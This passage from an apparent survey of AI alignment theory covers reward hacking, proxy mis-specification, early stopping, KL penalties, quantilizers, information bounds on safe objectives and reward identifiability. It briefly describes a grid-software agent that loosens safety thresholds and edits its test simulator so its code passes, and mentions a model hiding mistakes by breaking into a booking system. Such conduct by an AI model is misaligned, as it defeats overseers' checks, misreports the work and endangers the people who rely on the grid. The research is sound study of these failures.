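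The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half of the time, has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.5, while one that always cleans only the kitchen has a lower proxy score of 0 but a higher true score of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical of environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The same is true of any set that contains all sufficiently small variations on some policy, such as the set of policies whose scores are within a fixed distance of the best, or the set of policies that are almost deterministic. Restricting a system to good or predictable behaviour therefore does not guarantee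 that two reward functions are unhackable.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is then a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the expected reward grows as the frequencies move in that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

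For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction to this theorem by adding the condition that the action frequencies of the policies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward function can only agree with the first about which is better, reverse that ranking, or score them equally. The finite case is of limited practical use because training usually adjusts a network's probabilities continuously.

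The 2026 paper extends the theory to *world models*, which predict the results of actions so that a system can plan. Even with a perfect reward function, a system that plans with an imperfect world model may rank the worse of two policies higher. On any set that contains all small variations on some policy, this error is possible for at least one pair of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or every policy has the same value under either the model or the environment. The paper finds no guarantee for finite sets like that of Skalse and colleagues. This is less worrying because, in the counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly.

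The paper also shows how far ahead a system can plan without serious mistakes. Call a mistake serious if the world model prefers one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error the model makes about the probability of any event after a single action. Serious mistakes are impossible if the effective planning horizon, in steps, is at most

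H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. A model 100 times as accurate extends H only to 101 steps. This guarantee, like the 2ε bound on regret, depends on the largest error rather than the average.

### Hackable does not mean harmful

Suppose the true objective is x + y and the proxy is 1.01x + y, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The pair is hackable, but maximising the proxy always brings the true objective within 0.01 of its maximum. The proxy that gives one bad outcome a score of 9 is also hackable, and the theorem applies to it equally, although maximising it produces the worst possible result.

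Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a system is unlikely to discover. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change by chance.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that takes account of results. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse true result than that policy does. Under this definition, the score of 9 is hackable if the reference policy picks outcomes at random. The slight misweighting is hackable only if the reference policy was already almost perfect.

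### Accuracy on the training data

Developers can measure a reward model's average error on a set of data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the data give some probability to every action in every state, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

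The two results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the rarest behaviour in the data. If a harmful behaviour makes up one in 10,000 examples, a reward model can overrate it by 10 points while adding only 0.001 to the average error. If it makes up one in a million, the same overrating adds only 0.00001. Strong optimisation tends to make such rare behaviour common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same process in language models, where training leads to outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

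Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the geometry of action frequencies to explain why the true score often rises before it falls. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy toward higher proxy reward, which raises the true score if the angle between the proxy and true reward functions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side, it must follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true score.

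For example, let each policy be a point (x, y), with a proxy score of x and a true score of x + y. The directions in which the two scores increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Policies are possible only if 2x + y ≤ 4 and y ≥ −2. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves to (2, 0), where both scores are 2. After that, x can rise only if y falls twice as fast. Training ends at (3, −2), where the proxy score has risen to 3 and the true score has fallen to 1.

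If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop training when the gain in proxy score per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. Up to that point, training cannot lower the score under any reward function within θ of the proxy, but further training would lower it under at least one. In the example, the length is 1 and sin 45° is about 0.71. The gain is 1 on the way to (2, 0) and about 0.45 afterwards, so training stops at (2, 0). If x had been the true objective, stopping there would have given up a third of the attainable score.

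The rule works very well for the 10,000 outcomes with one error, where the angle is about 6 degrees. If the system starts by choosing among all outcomes at random, the first stretch of training eliminates the other bad outcomes and raises the probability of the overrated one to about 0.1 per cent. Stopping there gives a true value of about 0.998, compared with −1 if training continues to the end.

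Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The proxies were mixtures of two random reward functions, so this figure is not an estimate of how often realistic proxies fail. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of training data, but an estimate based on ordinary behaviour may miss rare errors.

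### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly limit optimisation with a penalty instead. They maximise

E[U] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this training, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average under π of log(π/π₀). This KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point.

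Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, the probability of an error above x might be 1/x². The starting policy would then make an error above 10,000 once in 100 million answers. If a trained policy does so once in 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by about 20, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.01. If it instead makes errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the score rises by the same amount and the divergence is less than 0.0002. In both cases the true value hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before.

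Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Capping the reward rules them out, though a cap can itself be a mis-specification. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On text written by a language model, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards found little to exploit. Using the best sequences in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

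With light tails and independent errors, reducing the penalty should always raise the true value, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured declines. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy adds noise with standard deviation 2 to outputs with true values between −1 and 1, and is exact for the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But the noise produces extreme scores more often than extreme true values do, so the highest scores go to ordinary outputs. The average true value of the top scorers cannot rise much above 1, however strict the selection.

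The penalty can also perform poorly when no error is extreme. For the 10,000 outcomes, the best choice of β gives a true value of about 0.54, compared with 0.998 for the stopping rule. The penalised policy multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential function of its score, so a β low enough to eliminate most bad outcomes also makes the overrated one common.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* with the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions with acceptable risks, such as the strategies that human traders might use. It ranks these actions by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities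 from the base distribution.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If one human strategy in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 crashes it with probability at most one in 10,000. The designers don't have to know which strategies are dangerous. The bound also holds for heavy-tailed errors, because the quantilizer can make a rare error at most 100 times as likely, whereas the policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 made one 100,000 times as likely.

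In exchange, the quantilizer performs somewhat worse. In the example with equal normal noise, a random pick from the top 1 per cent has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000 candidates. The loss is greater when good actions are extremely rare in the base distribution. The bound also weakens over a series of separate choices. Ten choices with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If the base distribution already carries a substantial risk of disaster, the bound for the top 1 per cent isn't useful, because it allows up to 100 times that risk.

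### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

The most damaging results above concern systems that search very thoroughly. Training is usually less thorough, and some errors then make no difference or even improve the result. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study *policy gradient* methods, which make outputs more likely if they score above the current average. In a simplified model, training raises the number that determines an output's probability at the rate

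π(y) (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the average reward. Common outputs therefore gain faster than rare ones with similar rewards.

In one example from Shang and colleagues, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre output starts with a probability of 10 per cent and the best with 0.1 per cent, the average reward is about −0.82, and the mediocre output gains almost 90 times as fast as the best one. The policy soon produces the mediocre output nearly all the time, and learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best output can be arbitrarily long if that output is rare enough at the start. A proxy that gives the mediocre output −1 avoids this delay, so training on it can reach the best output much sooner than training on the true objective.

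This proxy is hackable because it ranks a policy that gives a worthless answer 99 times out of 100 and the best answer once above a policy that always gives the mediocre answer. It is not mis-specified, since it does not change which policy scores best. A proxy can therefore be hackable whether optimizing it leads to an improvement or a disaster.

Shang and colleagues identify two kinds of error that are usually harmless. One is a wrong score that is still below the initial average, since training generally makes such outputs less likely. The other is a wrong score for an output that the initial policy almost never produces. An error of this second kind that is harmless in a short training run may matter in a longer one, because the guarantee requires an exponentially smaller initial probability as training time increases.

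The proofs assume a simple kind of policy, exact gradients and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In other cases, giving half the reward for each worked and the stricter reward failed.

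They also developed a measure of reward-model accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless. Across 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted a language model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

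## Theory: how much information a safe objective needs

Designers could avoid harmful errors by specifying an objective in more detail. This detail can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The number of bits they need depends partly on the number of possible outcomes, but much more on how closely people's preferences follow regular patterns.

Suppose n yes-or-no features describe an outcome completely, so there are 2ⁿ outcomes. If an objective only sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible objectives, and specifying one takes 2ⁿ bits. That is 1,024 bits for ten features and about a million for 20. Now suppose designers know that each feature has a weight and that an outcome is acceptable when the weights of its features add up to more than a fixed threshold. If they write each weight with 8 bits, they need only 80 bits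 for ten features and 160 for 20.

The right objective can be short to state even when the number of possible objectives is huge. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position expresses the player's aim exactly. In general, a table of rewards needs a number for every combination of state and action, but a neural network can calculate all of these numbers from far fewer parameters.

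The saving is real only if the assumed structure is right. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs, but taking both is dangerous. No choice of weights and threshold can express this, because if each drug alone passes the threshold, both together pass it too. Designers could add an 8-bit weight for every pair of features, but only if they know that pairs matter. The added weights would take another 360 bits for 10 features and 1,520 for 20, which is still far less than a full table.

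A short objective can also be badly wrong. One of Van Roy's examples has only three rewards: 0 in an ordinary state, −1 per step in an intermediate state, and 20 for reaching the goal, after which the system returns to the ordinary state. If leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average, the best policy is to keep cycling through the states, which earns about 0.19 per step. If the designers instead give the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal, the best policy under these rewards is to stay there forever. Its true value is −1 per step, the worst possible. Van Roy describes a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on people's comparisons of clips of play stalled at the top of a ladder that it had to climb to reach a key.

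### Excluding every disastrous proxy

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a proxy must be to exclude disaster altogether. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and training guarantees that the proxy differs from the true objective in at most a share β of them. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximising it always leads to the worst possible value. If people regard no state as perfect, and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when

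β ≥ 1/(number of states).

A proxy can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one state, so only a perfect match excludes every catastrophic proxy. Suppose a system controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that scores the crash at 1 and the rest correctly is wrong about only a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches, one wrong setting would be less than a millionth of the total. The tolerance for error is larger if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then also underrate all of those.

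This result shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues point out that estimating this likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies.

They also consider proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Maximising such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. The damage can therefore be no greater than in the worst such state, but some proxy does lead there. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Knowing which attributes matter reduces the possible harm, but how much depends on the available trade-offs.

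### Why one safe outcome is not enough

Designers need the system to choose an acceptable outcome, which does not require excluding every disastrous proxy. If they knew which outcomes the system could bring about, they could specify an acceptable one in at most 20 bits when there are 20 features. They usually do not know this, and Marklund and colleagues calculate how much more information they need as a result.

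Their result applies to *outcome-based* objectives, which they call consequentialist. These score what happens, regardless of how the system brought it about. An *action-based* objective, which they call deontological, scores the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they imitate what people did. An outcome-based objective lets designers reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also rewards any other strategy that scores well, including ones the designers would have forbidden.

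Marklund and colleagues compare the system's performance with two reference values. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but doing little harm. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result of competently maximising a reward function unrelated to people's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition, so V̄ may be much lower than V₀. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between V̄ and V₀.

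The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment could bring that outcome about. Designers are uncertain about the environment, so they have to average this probability over the environments they consider possible. Let p be the largest such average for any outcome. Let v be the safety threshold, and let q be V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the results that V̄ averages. If the system performs at least as well as v, the information that its proxy contains about the true objective is at least

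d(v, q)/p bits,

where

d(v, q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

This is Theorem 1. The function d is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an average attainability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) of information about the true objective.

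### The idea of the proof

In a simplified case from the paper, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1 per cent are safe and one in a million is attainable. Each outcome has a random label from 1 to a million, and only outcomes with the label set by the environment are attainable. The system looks for the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score.

Designers do not know which label the environment will pick, so the proxy has to work for a typical label. For any one label, raising the chance of a safe choice from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes 2.3 bits. Designers cannot use information about outcomes with one label to predict outcomes with another, so they need 2.3 million bits in total for the million labels.

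We can think of the designers as writing a list of safe outcomes long enough that the system can probably reach at least one. A list of 700,000 would give it a slightly better than even chance. The designers could identify each entry by how many outcomes they skipped to find it, which takes about 8 bits on average, so the whole list would take about 5.7 million bits. In this simplified case, the lower bound is therefore fairly close to a sufficient amount of information.

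Doing nothing is safe in this model, but that does not contradict the result. Designers who could tell the system to follow an uninformed policy would get V₀ without conveying any preferences. However, an outcome-based objective cannot include that instruction, because it scores only outcomes and the instruction is about actions.

### What makes the requirement large

The simplified case has infinitely many outcomes, and so infinitely many possible objectives, but the bound is finite. It depends on how uncertain designers are about which outcomes the system will be able to reach.

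The bound depends much more on attainability than on the rarity of safe outcomes. Reducing q from one in a hundred to one in a million raises d from 2.3 to about 9 bits and makes the bound about four times as large, while reducing attainability by the same factor of 10,000 makes the bound 10,000 times as large.

Extra tools can raise or lower the bound. If they let the system reach outcomes it previously could not, attainability rises and the bound falls. But they may also lead to many new outcomes, each of which designers can count on less. They may make an unrelated goal more destructive, which reduces q and raises the bound. The theorem therefore does not establish that a more capable system always needs a more detailed objective.

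### A coding agent for an electricity grid

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most cuts result from protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce cuts, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

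Designers could correct this objective once they noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that any particular failure can be fixed, but argue that there are too many to list in advance. An outcome here is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. Any given outcome is unlikely to be attainable, so designers might need to specify millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

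This estimate is probably far too high. A terabyte may be the length of a complete record, but the theorem counts only the bits that separate safe outcomes from the rest. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, identifying one takes about 7 bits, however long the records are. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) were safe. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all conceivable records, since nearly all of those are gibberish, but an agent that understands its environment can exclude most gibberish without help from the designers. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe and attainabilities are between one in a million and one in a billion, the theorem requires between 290 kilobytes and 290 megabytes.

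### When similar outcomes have similar values

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about another blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows some generalisation. It divides outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the largest average attainability of a whole group.

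How much this helps depends on whether outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable together. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, about one group in a thousand contains an attainable outcome, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. If instead either all or none of the outcomes in a group are attainable, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect something closer to the second case, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable.

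Their argument is weaker for broad groups. Designers may have no idea whether the system can produce one exact sequence of sensor readings, but they can be almost sure that it can keep the grid running roughly as it does now. A group that contains all such futures has an attainability close to 1, so the theorem guarantees only that a few bits are needed. The theorem would give its strongest result only if every group of outcomes with the same value were hard to reach.

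Rewards may also have structure that groups do not capture. A proxy never needs more information about the true objective than it takes to state that objective. If the true objective is a weighted sum of 20 features, 160 bits are enough, no matter how unlikely each outcome is to be attainable. Whether people's preferences can be stated in a kilobyte or only in a petabyte is an empirical question, which the theorem does not address because it assumes that there are no regularities.

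### A new definition of catastrophe

The bound also depends on the primordial value being low. If maximising an unrelated goal left people moderately well off, so that q was 0.4, then d would fall to about 0.03 bits, and the 2.3 million bits would become about 29,000. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy stop using the primordial value as a reference. They explain that its meaning depended on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve in the environment, which is not obvious.

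They rejected the two comparisons that theorists commonly use, with the best possible result and with the worst. A system can fall far short of the best result and still make people better off. The worst result is what a capable and malicious agent would produce, but the usual concern is harm as a side effect. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without intending to, and the animals would be much worse off if people set out to torture them.

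The new definition uses the *baseline value*, V∅, which is what people get if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value*, V⊥, which is the value of a future unrelated to their preferences. To make "unrelated" precise, the definition draws this future from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

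V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

With η = 0, any result no better than the baseline qualifies, while with η = 1, a result qualifies only if the system has destroyed everything that made the baseline better than an unrelated future. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the result only slightly worse than the baseline.

In one example, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid. People want to be near one square and away from another, and they have already moved some distance towards the good one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position they have already reached and 3.7 from further progress they would make without the agent. The orthogonal value is zero. Because the definition treats lost future progress the same way as lost past achievements, an agent that froze the world in its present state would be η-catastrophic for η up to about 0.47, even though it destroyed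 nothing that already existed.

Another example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. In the example, people have built a city in a world of a billion blocks, each of which is one of 440 types. A short program can describe a world in which every block is chosen at random. Such a world would almost certainly contain no city, but it would also not contain buildings shaped like giant spiders, the outcome the designer fears most. Someone could invent a programming language in which the ideal city had the shortest description, but the paper treats such languages as pathological.

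### Preferences and the world people already have

The same paper gives three reasons why the existing world contains information about what people want. People have already changed it to suit themselves, they will keep doing so, and evolution has fitted some of their preferences to it. For example, people evolved to need the amount of oxygen already in the air.

These reasons count against another assumption of Theorem 1, that the true objective is independent of what the system can reach. A capable system can usually leave much of the world as it is, and the world already contains many things that people value. Outcomes that are easy to reach in this way are therefore more likely to be acceptable than outcomes chosen at random.

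Designers could use this connection in a short objective such as "keep things roughly as they are". The theorem excludes such an objective because it refers to the environment, and the model's proxy can contain no information about the environment beyond what the true objective implies. In practice, a system could observe the world to find out what the instruction means. Designers would not have to list a million safe outcomes, but they would still have to decide which changes matter, and they would give up benefits that require large changes.

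### Asking once the options are known

Theorem 1 requires so much information largely because the objective is fixed before anyone knows what the system can reach. In the simplified case, if designers learned which label the environment had picked, they would need to prepare only for that label, and the lower bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should keep learning people's preferences as it works, by receiving feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and observing the environment. Van Roy makes the same point with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much harm.

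Communication can also be expensive when the parties start from different beliefs. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies perfectly rational people and AI systems that exchange messages until they agree about the value of each objective. Two parties with one objective need to agree to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If there are D possible states, they can do so with a number of messages roughly proportional to

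D + 1/(ε²δ²).

For 20 yes-or-no features, D is about a million. If the parties start with the same beliefs, an earlier result gives a message count roughly proportional to 1/(δε²), regardless of the number of states. When ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Shared background beliefs can therefore reduce the number of messages far more than a better choice of questions can. Nayebi's formula is an upper limit, so faster methods may exist for two parties and one objective. But Nayebi proves a lower limit that grows with the number of objectives and the number of parties.

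People also have to understand what the system is asking about. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) models a person and an AI system that differ in how many distinctions they can make, and finds that the amount of communication needed grows with the gap. The paper gives the form of this relationship but no figures for particular models. This result suggests that asking may become harder as systems become more capable, even if the number of questions stays the same.

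Feedback does not remove the need for an objective, either. The blog post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that a proposal to adjust the reward function during learning according to users' satisfaction will not work. In this proposal, the adjusted rewards serve the top-level goal of user feedback, which is itself an objective fixed in advance. A system could raise satisfaction by hiding its mistakes, like the model in Dragan's example that broke into a restaurant's booking system.

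### Systems that do not optimise perfectly

Theorem 1 concerns a system that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy score. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns a weaker system that starts from the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, then for any positive limit on the information, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation let the system do better than V₀.

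The proof builds the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number and adding independent random noise. This proxy is right on average, so a little optimisation helps. With a multiplier of 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a million outcomes, the proxy contains at most about 72 bits of information about the true objective.

The improvement can be very small. Suppose each starting policy leads to its own outcome, and the true values of these outcomes are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. Choosing the policy with the best proxy score from a million would then gain only about 0.002. The theorem also allows designers to use a proxy whose errors are pure noise, whereas human judgements often err in the same direction. The theorem supports limiting optimisation when information is scarce, but it does not show that a limited system will be very useful or how designers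 could find the right limit.

Many existing systems fit the theoretical model less well. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early and then release it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system does not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective when people use it, but they leave open whether it might act as if it did. *Foom & Doom 2*, another blog post, argues that most of language models' competent behaviour comes from imitation, which makes helpful and honest behaviour easy to obtain. It predicts that future systems will depend on reinforcement learning instead. The bound becomes more relevant as training relies more on rewarding results and less on imitation.

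### Does training text count?

Marklund and colleagues describe the required information as a message from the designers, but in their mathematics, any information about the true objective that reaches the proxy counts. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people want. If designers build a reward model from a language model, whatever the model retains from that text about people's preferences counts toward the requirement. A safe objective could therefore require millions of bits without designers having to write millions of bits themselves. But text also describes the world, so a proxy built from it contains information about the environment. This breaks one of the theorem's conditions, and the bound may then not apply in its original form.

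The table compares the amounts of information. It assumes 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text at four bytes each, and a reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 20 features | 160 |
| Full table of acceptable outcomes for 20 features | 1 million |
| Theorem 1, attainability of one in a million | 2.3 million |
| Theorem 1, attainability of one in a billion | 2.3 billion |
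| Most that the reward model can store | 110 billion |
| Training text, before compression | 480 trillion |
| One million terabytes, the low end of the estimate by Marklund and colleagues | 8 million trillion |

If only one bit in a million of the text carried new, relevant information about preferences, the text would supply 480 million bits. That is about 200 times the requirement if attainability is one in a million, but about a fifth of it if attainability is one in a billion. A million terabytes is about 17,000 times the size of the whole corpus, and no reward model of this size could store it. Whether the required information is already available therefore depends mostly on attainability and on how rare safe outcomes are, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

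The information also has to affect the objective, and as Dragan noted, developers have no dependable way to ensure that it does. Each human choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so providing even 2.3 million bits through comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

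## Theory: what behaviour and feedback can rule out

Designers who cannot write down the true objective can try to infer it from what people do, or from how people judge a system's behaviour. Each observation excludes some candidate objectives. But if two candidates predict the same observations, more evidence of that kind cannot distinguish them.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. A constant reward is always one of them, because every policy is equally good when every action earns the same. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the constant reward, but the choice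 among the others then depends on a convention rather than evidence.

A constant reward can explain any behaviour only if people always choose a best action. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it cannot do so under models in which people choose better actions more often, but not always. Under such a model, someone with a constant reward would act at random, so any regular habit rules out a constant reward.

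### Two rewards with the same best policy

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. Let γ be the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to every state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting state's number remains, and the ranking of policies does not change because that number is the same for every policy.

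For example, suppose a courier can take a parcel from a depot straight to a customer, or through a workshop that improves the parcel but adds a step. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the workshop and 0 for the depot and the customer.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 8 | 8 |
| Depot to workshop | 0 | 9 |
| Workshop to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Total value of the workshop route | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

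Both rewards make the workshop route best. Under the first, the courier seems to care about delivering a good parcel, and under the second, about visiting the workshop. If the courier could also wait at the workshop, each step of waiting would lower its total under the second reward by 1, so it would still leave at once.

### What unlimited evidence settles

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited evidence of various kinds. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining functions would lead to the same result in use. For example, the ambiguity between the courier's two rewards is harmless for anyone who only wants a policy for the same deliveries.

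The reward is also ambiguous when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose a mountain road is clear half the time and snowy half the time. A driver who gets 1 in either case and a driver who gets 100 on a clear road and −98 on a snowy one both expect 1, so they make the same choices. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves these averages *S′-redistribution*. The term also covers any change to the reward for a result that no action can currently produce.

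The table summarises some of their findings. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if the person acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The comparisons are between clips of behaviour of any length, and the person judging them makes either no errors or Boltzmann-type errors.

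| Unlimited evidence | What remains open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? | Enough in a changed environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every best action in every state | All rewards with the same best actions | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | No |
| Error-free comparisons | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes everything except the order of rewards and which are zero | Not always | Not always |
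| Comparisons with Boltzmann errors | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes | Yes, if no impossible move becomes possible |

Comparisons with errors are more informative than perfect ones because the frequency of errors shows how much better one clip is than another. In the first section's example, the true objective gives three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy gives them 0, 9 and 10. Error-free comparisons cannot distinguish the two objectives, since both rank the outcomes in the same order. With β = 1, however, a person would choose the middle outcome over the worst about 73 per cent of the time if the middle outcome is worth 1, and 99.99 per cent of the time if it is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form. If a judge's errors come from fatigue or a bad camera angle, for example, their frequency does not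 show how much better one clip is.

### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. If the chance of snow rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the driver with equal rewards still expects 1 from the mountain road. The other driver expects 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 98, or about −1, so prefers to stay at home.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If the evidence leaves redistribution open and an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, the learned reward for that action can take any average value and still fit the evidence perfectly. The same happens when a system gains a tool that makes new results possible, since behaviour without the tool could not show what people thought of those results.

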